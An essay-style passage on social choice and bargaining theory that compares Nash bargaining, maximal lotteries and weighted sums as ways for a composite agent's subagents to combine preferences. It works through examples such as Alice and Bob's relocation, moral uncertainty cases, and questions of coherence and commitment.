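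The Nash solution also guarantees every subagent a minimum. This follows from Garrabrant's rescaling argument. If we divide each subagent's utilities by what it gets from the Nash solution, no lottery has a weighted average above 1. Now take the favourite option of subagent i. Because nobody's utility is negative, the weighted average for this option is at least

wᵢ × (i's highest possible utility) / (i's utility from the Nash solution)

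This can't exceed 1 either, so the Nash solution gives subagent i at least its weight times its highest possible utility. For example, a subagent with a weight of 0.4 always gets at least 40% of the utility it would get if it decided alone. A maximal lottery doesn't guarantee this, even to a minority with 49% of the weight.

When several subagents each want only their own option, only maximizing a weighted product gives each a chance equal to its weight. Suppose the composite instead maximized a weighted sum of f(uᵢ) for some smooth, increasing function f. If each subagent's chance s equals its weight, then s × f′(s) must be the same for all of them, or shifting some probability would raise the total. This must hold for any weights, so f′(s) is proportional to 1/s and f is the logarithm, which makes maximizing the sum equivalent to maximizing the product. Heitzig and Simmons (2020), in *Efficient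 democratic decisions via nondeterministic proportional consensus*, reach the same conclusion.

Nash bargaining may give a subagent only a chance of getting what it wants, rather than a guaranteed share. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat the moral theories that a person finds plausible as bargainers, each weighted by the person's confidence in it. They consider a donor, James, who is torn between fighting poverty and helping animals. Both of his theories value each charity in proportion to the money it gets. As with the cake, Nash bargaining ranks a suitably weighted coin flip for the whole sum as highly as splitting it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be equally happy to flip the coin.

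### How much each subagent cares

In the decision with weights of 60% and 40%, the majority subagent gains 0.3 if its favourite replaces the compromise, and the minority loses 0.7. The maximal lottery ignores the difference because 60% of the weight prefers the majority's favourite. Under the Nash solution, mixing in a small chance of that favourite changes the logarithm of the product at a rate of

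0.6 × 0.3/0.7 − 0.4 × 0.7/0.7 ≈ −0.14

so the change isn't worth making. Moving towards the minority's favourite is worse still. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use the same utilities as an example and find that the compromise wins for any weights between 0.3 and 0.7. If the compromise were worth only 0.3 to each subagent, the Nash solution would drop it and give the two favourites 60% and 40%. The maximal lottery would again choose the majority's favourite.

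The weighted sum also picks the compromise, which scores 0.7 against 0.6 for the majority's favourite and 0.4 for the minority's. But this result depends on how the utilities are scaled. If we halve the minority's utilities, the compromise scores 0.56 and the majority's favourite wins with 0.6, even though no subagent's preferences have changed. With less even weights of 80% and 20%, the weighted sum always picks the majority's favourite, while the Nash solution picks it only a third of the time and otherwise picks the compromise.

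The maximal lottery, the weighted sum and the Nash solution can all choose differently when a compromise leaves someone out. *Fair group decisions via non-deterministic proportional consensus* (Heitzig, Simmons and Constantino, 2024) discusses a group of three factions in which two share a compromise that the third dislikes. Suppose the factions have 40%, 30% and 30% of the weight, and the compromise is worth 0.9 to the first two. The maximal lottery chooses the first faction's favourite with only 40% support, because factions with no stake in a vote abstain and the favourite wins every pairwise vote. The weighted sum always chooses the compromise. The Nash solution chooses the compromise 70% of the time and the third faction's favourite 30% of the time.

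In the anarchy example, the Nash solution picks a leader at random when anarchy is worth less than 1/3 to each voter, and picks anarchy when it is worth more. The Nash solution never picks a lottery if another would be better for everyone, so it avoids the mistake that maximal lottery-lotteries make when anarchy is worth 0.4.

In the evening with weights of 1/3, 1/4 and 5/12, the maximal lottery doesn't depend on how much the second choices are worth. If they are worth almost nothing, the Nash solution gives each activity a probability close to the weight of the subagent that wants it, so work gets about twice its probability under the maximal lottery. If second choices are worth 0.5, the Nash solution becomes 5/12 work, 1/6 exercise and 5/12 sleep. Work's probability rises because it is the second choice of Comfort, the subagent with the most weight.

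Strength of preference also matters when theories bargain over several decisions together. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal confidence in two theories. Utilitarianism slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Commonsense morality strongly opposes the killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Jenny flips a coin for each. If they bargain over both together, each theory concedes the decision on which its preference is weaker, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. Combining the decisions wouldn't help under a maximal lottery. If either theory had slightly more weight, it would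 determine both decisions.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider it a problem for bargaining that the outcome depends on which decisions are grouped together, since the choice of grouping seems arbitrary. This is a real problem, but both theories do worse under the coin flips than under the joint bargain, which is a reason to favor larger bargains.

### What happens without an agreement

In the 60% and 40% decision, suppose the minority would get 0.6 instead of 0 if bargaining failed. The compromise now gives it a gain of only 0.1. If the composite mixes in the minority's favourite with probability s, the product of the gains is

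[0.7(1 − s)]^0.6 × (0.1 + 0.3s)^0.4

which is highest at s = 0.2. The majority's utility falls from 0.7 to 0.56 and the minority's rises from 0.7 to 0.76, though the options are the same as before. The maximal lottery still picks the majority's favourite, which gives the minority less than it would get from no agreement at all.

More generally, if the minority would get d without an agreement, the Nash solution stays at the compromise until d reaches 0.5. Above that, it gives the minority's favourite a probability of 2d − 1. A subagent that could get nearly everything it wants without an agreement would therefore get nearly everything in the bargain, despite having only 40% of the weight.

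A subagent with a weak fallback can lose even when it has nearly all the weight. Suppose one subagent has 99% of the weight and another has 1%, and each wants only its own option. If they deadlock, the small subagent gets 0 and the large one gets −100. The large subagent then gains at least 100 from agreeing to either option, and getting its own option adds very little to that. The Nash solution therefore always picks the small subagent's option. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt derive the general condition for this result. They see it as a possible form of fanaticism, in which a theory that someone hardly believes determines what they do.

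People can often observe what happens when negotiations fail, but this is harder to observe for the parts of one mind. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest several candidates for the disagreement point, including doing nothing, the worst available outcome for each party, and random dictatorship. In the 60% and 40% decision, random dictatorship would give the subagents 0.6 and 0.4. With that disagreement point, the Nash solution puts about 88% on the compromise and 12% on the majority's favourite.

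Using the worst available outcome has a strange side effect. In another of their examples, a grant-maker is torn between a utilitarianism that counts all animals and one that counts only humans:

| Proposal | All animals | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash for poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that harms rats | −50 | 0 |

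Suppose the theories have equal weight. Without the migraine proposal, their worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution is to fund the eradication. Adding the proposal lowers the first theory's worst outcome to −50, and the Nash solution is then to fund the cash transfers. So a proposal that neither theory favors changes the decision, at the expense of the theory that rates it lowest. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt avoid this by taking the worst outcomes from the Pareto frontier only.

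### Adding an option

Suppose the composite adds a lottery over existing options as a new option. Each subagent values it at its expected utility, which is a weighted average of the utilities of the existing options, so the new option and any mixture that includes it were already in the feasible set. The fallback doesn't change either, even if it is the worst outcome for each subagent, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The Nash product therefore has its maximum at the same point, and every subagent gets the same utility as before. Under maximal lotteries, adding such an option can change the subagents' utilities, as the anarchy example showed.

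A genuinely new option can have odd effects under both rules. *Distortion in Online Voting* (2026) gives an example for maximal lotteries. If two of three voters prefer option 1 to option 2, option 2 has no chance. Adding a third option that creates a symmetric cycle raises its chance to 1/3. Heitzig and colleagues found a milder example for the Nash solution:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
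|---|---|---|---|
| First voter | 1 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Second voter | 0 | 3/4 | 1 |

With only options 1 and 2, the Nash solution chooses option 1 with probability 2/5. When option 3 is added, the second voter's share of the probability goes to it, option 2 is never chosen, and the probability of option 1 rises to 1/2.

### The case for each side

Majority rule needs much less information than bargaining, because a maximal lottery doesn't require a disagreement point or any measure of how strongly the subagents feel. This is a serious advantage when the only evidence is which of two options someone prefers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one that is bitterly and evenly divided, since both give a result of 50%.

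In this situation, the maximal lottery is in one sense as good as any rule can be. Halpern and colleagues consider people whose choices are partly random, but who pick the option they prefer more often when their preference is stronger. They report a proof that no rule that uses only the overall percentages can guarantee a smaller worst-case loss of average utility, apart from differences that become negligible as people choose more reliably. The guarantee is weak, because the best possible average utility can be roughly η/2 times what the maximal lottery achieves, where η measures how reliably people pick what they prefer. It gets worse as people become more reliable, because their mistakes reveal how much they care, and reliable people make fewer mistakes.

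However, Halpern and colleagues note that under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to work out the mix of preferences in the population. A composite that can observe how its subagents choose between gambles has even better evidence. Ignoring strength of preference then seems wasteful, though the composite would still need to find a disagreement point.

The main argument for bargaining is that a part of the agent shouldn't lose all its influence because it is slightly smaller than another. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) find it intuitive that someone torn between two moral theories should divide their donations in proportion to their confidence in each. But they argue that giving each theory its own share of the resources can be disastrous. In one of their cases, ten giraffes are trapped in one mineshaft and twenty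 canaries in another as water rises. One theory favours saving the giraffes and the other the canaries. Fully blocking one shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, partly blocking both kills all the animals, and blocking neither lets more than half of each group survive.

Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that the theories should bargain over the result, instead of each controlling its own share of the bricks. If the theories have equal weight and the fallback is that every animal dies, the Nash solution is to block neither shaft. If one theory had slightly more weight, a maximal lottery would save only the giraffes or only the canaries. Bargaining seems clearly better here. It needs little information to improve on the lottery, because both theories rank blocking neither shaft second and value it nearly as highly as their first choice.

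### Rules in between

One reader of Garrabrant's proposal suggested restricting the majority vote to lotteries that every subagent likes at least as much as random dictatorship. The composite would then find a maximal lottery-lottery among those. With two opposed subagents at 51% and 49%, only the proportional lottery qualifies, which is also the Nash solution. In the 60% and 40% decision with a compromise, the minority must get at least 0.4. The majority gets all the remaining gain, with its favourite chosen 43% of the time and the compromise 57%. Majority rule still determines how the gains from compromise are divided, but it can't leave the minority with less than random dictatorship would give it. Existence remains a problem because the vote results still change abruptly at ties.

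Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries, which still use pairwise votes but do as well as possible in the worst case over a range of weights. If the first of two opposed subagents has a weight between 41% and 61%, the robust lottery gives that subagent's favourite a probability of 55%. Shifting the range to 39% to 59% lowers the probability to 45%. This change is smaller than the maximal lottery's jump from 100% to zero, but someone has to choose the width of the range.

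Heitzig and colleagues studied two rules that distribute power proportionally, meaning that any group can guarantee its chosen option a probability equal to the group's share of the voters. One of them, the Nash Lottery, applies the Nash solution to ratings between 0 and 100, with the disagreement point at 0. Two practical drawbacks are that people can't calculate it by hand and that a higher rating for one option can help another. In one example, a voter doubles the rating of option 1, and the probability of option 3 rises from 0 to 1/2.

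Their other rule, Maximal Partial Consensus (MaxParC), treats a rating as conditional approval. A voter who rates an option at 20 approves it if fewer than 20% of all voters don't approve it. After determining who approves what, the rule draws one ballot at random. Among the options that ballot's voter approves, the one with the most approvals overall wins.

Suppose ten voters face the 60% and 40% decision, and each values their own favourite at 1, the compromise at 0.7 and the other side's favourite at 0. Each voter approves the compromise only if everybody else does. They all do, so the compromise wins for certain. If one voter withdrew, the others' approvals would lapse, and a lottery would choose the majority's favourite with 60% probability and the minority's with 40%. That lottery is worth 0.6 to the majority and 0.4 to the minority, both less than the compromise, so neither side has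 a reason to withdraw. The threat of the lottery plays the same role as the disagreement point in bargaining.

Heitzig and colleagues compared ten rules in almost three million simulated decisions. Average satisfaction, measured from 0 (a voter's least preferred option) to 1 (the favourite), was about 0.67 under plurality and three other common majority methods. It was 0.61 under the Nash Lottery, MaxParC and a simple Condorcet method, and 0.57 under random dictatorship. MaxParC picked a winner with certainty in about 19% of decisions and the Nash Lottery in about 11%. The majority methods did especially well when voters' preferences followed a spatial pattern, because there was often a central option that most voters preferred to a gamble.

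The losses in average utility were small compared with the inequality that majority rule caused. Range voting picks the option with the highest total rating. In more than three quarters of the decisions, the gap between the average voter and the worst-off voter under range voting was at least seven times the difference in average utility between range voting and MaxParC. The simulations didn't include maximal lotteries, so they show more about how much average utility is lost by giving voters proportional power in general than about the difference between the two rules in the table.

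Heitzig and colleagues also ran an online experiment in which 616 people voted in groups of five on how to divide money. In each round, one option favoured three of the five, and others offered a compromise. Participants used plurality for eight rounds and MaxParC for eight, then chose one of the two for two more rounds. Only 32% chose MaxParC, fewer than the 44.8% the researchers predicted for rational, purely self-interested people. Average earnings were similar, at 36.3 points per round under plurality and 35.5 under MaxParC, and over 68% of participants agreed that MaxParC was fair.

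People who found MaxParC hard to understand were more likely to choose plurality, and so were those who were more often in the majority. Computer players filled empty places in about half of the rounds, and the experiment didn't test the Nash Lottery. The effect of being in the majority is still directly relevant to composite agents, because if subagents chose their rule by majority vote, those that expected to win under majority rule would have good reason to keep it.

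## Does the combined agent have coherent preferences?

Decision theorists often call preferences coherent if they satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. A composite that adds up its subagents' utilities satisfies all four, but the rules that let it prefer a compromise or a lottery do not:

| How the composite compares lotteries | Completeness | Transitivity | Continuity | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
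| Weighted sum of utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted product of utilities | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote between single draws (maximal lotteries) | Yes | No | Yes | No |

The row for products describes Garrabrant's ranking, because Nash's own rule only picks a best outcome. Defenders of products and of maximal lotteries accept these violations but deny that they are mistakes.

### Alice, Bob and the job in California

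Garrabrant's argument against independence concerns a married couple who are choosing where to live for the rest of their lives. The couple is the composite agent, and Alice and Bob are its subagents. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob also has an 80% chance of a job offer in California, which he would like far more than either city. Alice likes California about as much as Boston. Garrabrant gives no utilities, but these fit the story:

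| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Alice | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With equal weights, the couple ranks lotteries by the product of the two expected utilities. If California is unavailable, Boston scores 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and Atlanta scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so they choose Boston.

Now suppose they are still waiting to hear about the job. Planning to move to California if possible and otherwise to Boston gives Bob an expected utility of 0.88 and Alice 0.2, for a product of 0.176. With Atlanta as the fallback, Bob gets 0.82 and Alice 0.28, for a product of 0.230. Adding the same 80% chance of California to both options reverses their order, which violates independence. The order reverses because Bob expects to do so well that Alice's wishes should decide where they go if the job falls through.

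The couple would also rather draw lots than choose either city outright. A 7/12 chance of Boston and a 5/12 chance of Atlanta gives Bob 0.275 and Alice 0.367, for a product of 0.101. As with the cake, no expected-utility maximizer could have that preference.

The economist Peter Diamond made a similar objection to Harsanyi in 1967. In Epstein and Segal's retelling in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* (1992), a government has one indivisible good and two identical people who want it. If the government doesn't mind which of them gets the good, independence makes it indifferent between giving the good to one of them and tossing a coin. Many people would say the coin toss is better because it gives both a fair chance.

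### The Dutch book objection

A Dutch book is a series of trades that an agent accepts one by one although together they leave it worse off. The couple seems vulnerable to one. They first choose the plan with Atlanta as the fallback. The job offer doesn't come, and someone offers to let them move to Boston instead for a penny. If they now compare only the two cities, they pay. They end up with the plan they ranked lower at the start, and they have lost a penny.

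Garrabrant replies that the couple would turn the trade down. They chose Atlanta because Bob does so well in the worlds where he gets the job, and they still count those worlds after learning that they aren't in one. Garrabrant calls this being updateless. The couple can do this even if they never discussed the fallback. If they had settled on California and then lost the offer overnight, they could ask what they would have agreed to beforehand and do that. *On The Independence Axiom* also argues that an agent can give up independence without becoming exploitable, and suggests that the agents least inclined to revise their own rules may be ones that violate independence.

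One reader was unsure what "prefer" could mean for a couple that ranks Boston above Atlanta but refuses to switch. The most sensible answer is that the couple ranks whole plans, and moving to Atlanta after losing a chance at California is part of a different plan from simply moving to Atlanta. This answers the Dutch book argument, but it makes the composite harder to predict, because an observer who knows its utilities and present options still needs to know what each subagent once stood to gain.

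### Compensation, facts and Harsanyi

A critic of Garrabrant's example proposed an insurance contract under which Bob compensates Alice if they end up in Boston. Suppose Bob can raise Alice's utility by 0.2 for every 0.1 he gives up. If the job falls through, they can move to Boston and Bob can give up 0.25 to raise Alice from 0.2 to 0.7. This leaves him with 0.15, so both do better than in Atlanta. At this exchange rate they should choose Boston whether or not California was ever possible, so their preference no longer reverses.

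Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum at that rate and then compensate whoever loses out, but he had picked a large decision because compensation would be difficult. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* reaches a similar conclusion. If both sides hold enough of some resource to compensate each other for any change, the Pareto frontier becomes flat, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both maximize the total surplus and split it equally. So the strength of the objection depends on whether subagents have anything to compensate each other with. Ambition and Comfort might be able to use free time, but a subagent with only one concern may have no use for any compensation.

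Another critic wanted to save independence by making the couple's utility depend on facts such as whether a job application had failed. "Atlanta after a failed job application" and "Atlanta" would then be different outcomes, so the couple could value them differently without violating any axiom. But recording only that the application failed isn't enough. With the utilities above, and if the couple don't draw lots, their fallback changes from Boston to Atlanta once the chance of an offer exceeds 1/18 (about 5.6%). After the same rejection, they would move to Boston if the chance had been 5% and to Atlanta if it had been 6%. The description of an outcome would therefore have to include how likely other outcomes used to be. With descriptions that detailed, independence would rule out almost no behaviour.

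A third critic appealed to Harsanyi's theorem and argued that if only a weighted sum of utilities satisfies the axioms, only a weighted sum deserves to be called a group's preferences. On this view, Nash bargaining is a way of making decisions that may be useful in practice but isn't an alternative to expected utility. Garrabrant asked why Bob should be able to have preferences if the couple can't. The question is fair because Bob may also be made up of subagents.

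Harsanyi's theorem can't settle this argument because it assumes that the group satisfies independence, which Diamond and Garrabrant deny. Mongin and Pivato (2018) emphasize that the theorem also doesn't extend well to Leonard Savage's version of decision theory, where agents have their own subjective probabilities. Economists treat Savage's version as standard, and it seems a better fit for subagents that differ in beliefs as well as goals.

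A rule can give up independence and still satisfy strict axioms. Epstein and Segal replace independence with two conditions that apply when a group is indifferent between two lotteries. The first is symmetry, which requires a mixture of 1/3 and 2/3 to be as good as the reverse mixture, and likewise for other proportions. The second requires an even mixture to be strictly better than either lottery if some members prefer one and some the other. Together with continuity and respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions imply that the group maximizes a quadratic function of its members' utilities. The product of two equally weighted utilities is such a function, but unequal weights violate symmetry. If Alice has a weight of 0.6, giving her the whole cake and giving Bob the whole cake both have a product of zero, but giving Alice a 60% chance of the cake and Bob a 40% chance is better than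 the reverse. Favoring Alice in this way seems right when subagents differ in influence, so symmetry is too strict for most composites.

Those who keep the independence axiom can use the relative utilitarian bargaining solution, which divides each side's gain by the largest gain available to it and maximizes the sum of these fractions. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is always what an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms would choose. Peitler then derives the relative utilitarian solution from the requirement that randomizing never makes a group strictly better or worse off, together with other standard conditions. *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency of the relative utilitarian solution* derives the same solution by replacing Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak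 linearity condition.

Alice and Bob can still change their minds under the relative utilitarian solution, because it maximizes a weighted sum within each decision but the weights change when the available options change. With only the two cities available, Bob can get at most 0.4 and Alice at most 0.6. Adding Bob's utility as a fraction of his maximum to Alice's as a fraction of hers, Boston scores 1 + 0.33 = 1.33 and beats Atlanta, which scores 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. When an 80% chance of California is available, Bob's maximum rises to 0.88. Falling back on Boston still scores 1.33, but falling back on Atlanta now scores 0.93 + 0.47 = 1.40, so they choose Atlanta as the fallback.

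### When bargaining again hurts everyone

The most serious published objection comes from ethics, where it is raised against ex-ante prioritarianism. This view gives more weight to benefits for people with worse prospects. It applies a strictly concave function to each person's expected well-being and adds up the results. If the function is the logarithm, this gives the same ranking as an equally weighted geometric mean, so any objection to that ranking applies to both.

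*Ex-Ante Prioritarianism Violates Sequential Ex-Ante Pareto* (Gustafsson 2021) describes a case in which following this view lowers everyone's expectations. In a numerical version, a coin is tossed, and if it lands heads, someone must either give Alice and Bob 1 each or give Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5. If it lands tails, the choice is the same with Alice and Bob swapped. After either result, the equal option has a product of 1 and the unequal one has 0.85, so the equal option is better on this view. But a plan made before the toss to take the unequal option whichever way the coin lands would have given each of them an expected 1.1 instead of 1. Gustafsson proves that every strictly concave function leads to cases like this.

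One of Garrabrant's readers suggested giving more to whichever subagent has had worse luck. The composite could take the geometric mean within each outcome and then an ordinary average over outcomes. This rule would satisfy independence, but in Gustafsson's case it would favour equality even before the toss, although both Alice and Bob expect more from the unequal plan. It would also never draw lots for something indivisible.

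Alice and Bob run into the same trouble if they bargain again after hearing about the job:

| Plan | With an offer | Without an offer | Bob | Alice | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall back on Boston | California | Boston | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.176 |
| Fall back on Atlanta | California | Atlanta | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.230 |
| Bargain after the news | 69% California, 31% Atlanta | 58% Boston, 42% Atlanta | 0.635 | 0.331 | 0.210 |
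| Bargain once over the whole plan | 87% California, 13% Atlanta | Atlanta | 0.725 | 0.322 | 0.234 |

The best plan overall turns down the job 13% of the time, a possibility that Garrabrant's story leaves out. Bargaining after the news leads to a different outcome, and a wasteful one, because both would do better if the couple agreed to turn down the job one time in five and always fall back on Atlanta. Bob would then get 0.676 and Alice 0.344.

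This gives the subagents a reason to commit to a plan in advance. Epstein and Segal work out how a group can remember its commitment. In their example, two people share one indivisible unit of health and two units of money, and the group maximizes the product of their utilities. Health is worth 10 to either of them, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives both an expected utility of 7. After the toss, splitting the money equally gives a product of 12 × 2 = 24, but giving it all to the loser gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the group would prefer to change the plan. If it always did, each person's expected utility before the toss would be only 6.5.

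Epstein and Segal's remedy is to change the group's function after the toss. If the winner has utility u₁ and the loser u₂, the group now maximizes

u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂

The extra terms come from what the two would have had if the coin had landed the other way, which is 2 for the winner and 12 for the loser. Splitting the money equally now scores 172, while giving it all to the loser scores 156, so the group keeps to its plan. Alice and Bob can do the same when the job falls through. If they multiply 0.8 + 0.2b by 0.16 + 0.2a, where b and a are their utilities for a city, Atlanta scores highest.

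Gustafsson objects that the starting point for this kind of commitment is arbitrary, because there is no clear reason why expectations from one past moment should matter more than those from any other. Starting from each person's first choice doesn't work if different people make the choices after heads and after tails, because each then bargains afresh. Starting from the beginning of time requires expectations for people who might never have existed. Gustafsson also objects that someone who keeps to the plan knowingly gives Alice 1.7 and Bob 0.5 when both could have had 1, which contradicts the idea that the worse off should have priority.

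This last objection is weaker against a composite agent, because its subagents can value the agreement for what they expected to gain from it without believing in priority for the worse off. The arbitrary starting point is a real difficulty, and Epstein and Segal's model doesn't specify one either. A mind has no obvious moment when its parts made the agreement, and a subagent that develops later never had the chance to agree.

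### Handing over to an expected-utility maximizer

If the subagents can agree on a complete plan, they may not need to remember the bargain at all. By Garrabrant's rescaling argument, if we divide each subagent's gain over the disagreement point by gᵢ, its gain at the Nash outcome, no feasible outcome has a higher weighted average than the Nash outcome. The Nash outcome therefore also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum of utilities:

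(w₁/g₁)u₁ + (w₂/g₂)u₂ + … + (wₙ/gₙ)uₙ

Each subagent's coefficient is its weight divided by its gain. The more a subagent gains from the bargain, the less each further unit of its utility counts.

Under the couple's best plan, Bob gains 0.725 and Alice 0.322, so Alice's coefficient is 2.25 times Bob's. With Bob's coefficient set to 1, Boston scores 0.4 + 2.25 × 0.2 = 0.85, while Atlanta and California both score 1.45. The couple could hand the decision to an agent that maximizes this weighted sum. If the job fell through, the agent would choose Atlanta without considering what Bob might have had, and it would refuse to pay for a move to Boston. It would make these choices because of Alice's larger coefficient, whereas the couple had to rely on memory.

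However, if the offer arrives, the agent is indifferent between Atlanta and California, while the plan requires Atlanta 13% of the time. Depending on how the agent breaks the tie, Bob's expected utility could be anything from 0.1 to 0.82. The cake had the same problem, which arises whenever the Nash outcome lies inside a flat stretch of the Pareto frontier. The couple can solve it by drawing lots before handing over, raising Alice's coefficient slightly with probability 13% and lowering it slightly otherwise. Each possible successor then has a definite choice and satisfies all four axioms.

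The same device resolves an older example that one of Garrabrant's readers recalled. One AI wants to turn at least 60% of the universe into paperclips, another wants to turn at least 60% of it into staples, and neither cares about anything else. A merged AI that maximized an equally weighted sum of their utilities would pursue whichever goal was more likely to succeed, so the AI with the less promising goal would refuse to merge. The reader concluded that two rational AIs might agree only to merge into an irrational one. Another reader proposed that the AIs toss a coin they both trust, then build an AI with the winner's goal. The resulting AI maximizes expected utility, provided the loser doesn't back out.

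Subagents that bargain afresh at every choice can't hand over in this way. When Alice and Bob bargain over the two cities alone, they gain 0.367 and 0.275, so Alice's coefficient is 0.75 times Bob's. No single weighted sum has both this ratio and the earlier 2.25. In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) proved that a rule must maximize a weighted sum if it always picks a Pareto-optimal outcome and is linear. Linear means roughly that deciding before an uncertainty resolves gives the same expected utilities as deciding afterwards.

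A well-made bargain can therefore end in a coherent agent, as the expected-utility camp argues, although the bargain itself doesn't follow the axioms, as Garrabrant argues. One commenter objected that the weighted sum only rationalizes the result, since calculating the coefficients requires solving the bargaining problem first. A practical limit is that the plan has to cover everything the agent might face. The successor can score an option that nobody foresaw, but it will use coefficients that the subagents might not have accepted had they known about that option.

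### A utility function for pairs

Maximal lotteries need a different kind of utility. If work beats exercise, exercise beats sleep and sleep beats work, assigning one number to each activity can't represent those preferences. In 1982 Fishburn proposed assigning a number φ(p, q) to each pair of lotteries instead. The agent prefers p if the number is positive and q if it is negative. Fishburn's function is skew-symmetric, meaning that φ(q, p) = −φ(p, q), and bilinear, meaning that φ(p, q) is the average of φ over pairs of outcomes drawn independently from p and q.

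The average majority margin has both properties, so a composite that uses maximal lotteries has a skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility function φ, given by its table of margins. Ordinary expected utility is the special case φ(p, q) = u(p) − u(q), in which comparisons add up, so if a beats b by 1 and b beats c by 2, then a must beat c by 3. In an example from Brandl, a beats c by only 2, so no ordinary utility function fits the margins, even though they contain no cycle.

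The evening's cycle also shows how SSB preferences violate independence. With three equal subagents, work beats exercise by 1/3. Suppose a coin toss may force the person to go to bed early, and they must plan the evening in case it doesn't. The plan to work gives an even chance of work or sleep, and the plan to exercise gives an even chance of exercise or sleep. If we compare independent draws from the two plans, there are four equally likely cases:

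- Work against exercise: +1/3
- Work against sleep: −1/3
- Sleep against exercise: −1/3
- Sleep against sleep: 0

The plan to work loses by 1/12 on average, so before the toss the composite plans to exercise. If it then turns out that the person can stay up, a majority prefers to work. Under majority rule, as with Alice and Bob, the composite can therefore want to abandon its plan after the toss.

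These cycles don't always come from disagreement. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, give an example with just one ranking, known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox. Suppose Health likes running best, then swimming, then walking, then sleeping, and prefers whichever lottery is more likely to give the better draw:

- A certain walk beats a lottery with a 2/5 chance of running and a 3/5 chance of sleep, because the walk is better 3/5 of the time.
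- That lottery beats one with a 3/5 chance of swimming and a 2/5 chance of sleep. It gives the better draw 10/25 of the time and the worse draw 9/25 of the time.
- The swimming lottery beats the certain walk, because it is better 3/5 of the time.

So a composite made of one subagent with a perfectly transitive ranking can still have cyclic preferences between lotteries.

### What stays consistent

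Cyclic preferences expose an agent to a money pump. Someone who plans to sleep this evening pays a penny to exercise instead, another to work instead, and a third to return to the original plan. Brandl and Brandt quote Fishburn's reply that this argument "applies transitive thinking to an intransitive world", since it depends on the agent's preferences over money being transitive. They also point out that the person in a money pump chooses between only two options at a time. If the person could choose among all three activities and every mixture of them, they would choose 1/3 of each. No other mixture beats this one, so they would have no reason to pay for a swap.

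This second reply is better than the first, which doesn't return the pennies, but it works only if the swap is offered before the draw. Once the lottery has selected "work", a majority would again pay to sleep. The composite has to treat the lottery as its final choice, so it needs the same kind of commitment the couple needs. It also has to know at the start which options it will be offered.

With that commitment, the combined agent's choices keep a good deal of consistency. Brandl and Brandt consider two conditions on choices from different sets of lotteries, where each set includes all mixtures of its members. Contraction requires that a lottery chosen from a set is also chosen from any subset that contains it. Expansion requires that a lottery chosen from each of two sets is also chosen when the sets are combined. They prove that choices satisfy both conditions exactly when the chosen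 lotteries are the unbeaten ones under some continuous and convex preference relation, which need not be transitive. Convexity means, for example, that a lottery that beats two others also beats every mixture of them. SSB preferences are continuous and convex, so maximal lotteries satisfy both conditions.

In one example, a parliament of 100 delegates has four budget proposals. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10, and C beats A by 10. D beats B by 10 but loses to A and C by 80 each. The maximal lottery gives 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B and 2/3 to C. If D's supporters withdraw it, the lottery stays the same. But contraction does not apply if C is withdrawn, because the original lottery is then no longer available. So adding a third option can create a cycle and raise the chance of an option that used to lose, without violating either condition.

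The Nash solution does at least as well by this standard when the disagreement point stays fixed. Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives is the contraction condition for a rule with a single outcome, and the Nash solution also satisfies expansion because it maximizes one transitive ranking. Majority rule therefore needs a different argument in its favor, and Brandl and Brandt offer one based on a version of Arrow's theorem.

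In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship can produce transitive group preferences while respecting unanimous preferences and ignoring irrelevant options. Brandl and Brandt drop transitivity and let the group choose mixtures of options. With at least five options and a rich enough range of possible preferences, exactly one rule respects unanimous preferences, ignores irrelevant options and treats everyone alike. It adds up the individuals' SSB functions, and its best outcomes are the maximal lotteries. In this sense majority rule is also a sum of utilities, though each individual adds only +1, 0 or −1 when two options are compared.

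The theorem requires every individual to compare lotteries as Health did above, by which one is more likely to give the better draw. If individuals maximize expected utility instead, Brandl and Brandt show that Arrow's conditions and equal treatment are compatible only when each individual sorts the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable. This result depends on equal treatment, since they also construct a rule with weights in the ratio 2:3:4 that satisfies Arrow's conditions even though some individuals have slightly stronger preferences between some options than between others. So the theorem gives little support to majority rule among subagents that care how much better one option is than another.

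It gives none to maximal lottery-lotteries. Because their votes jump at ties, the composite's preferences between lotteries aren't continuous and have no SSB function.

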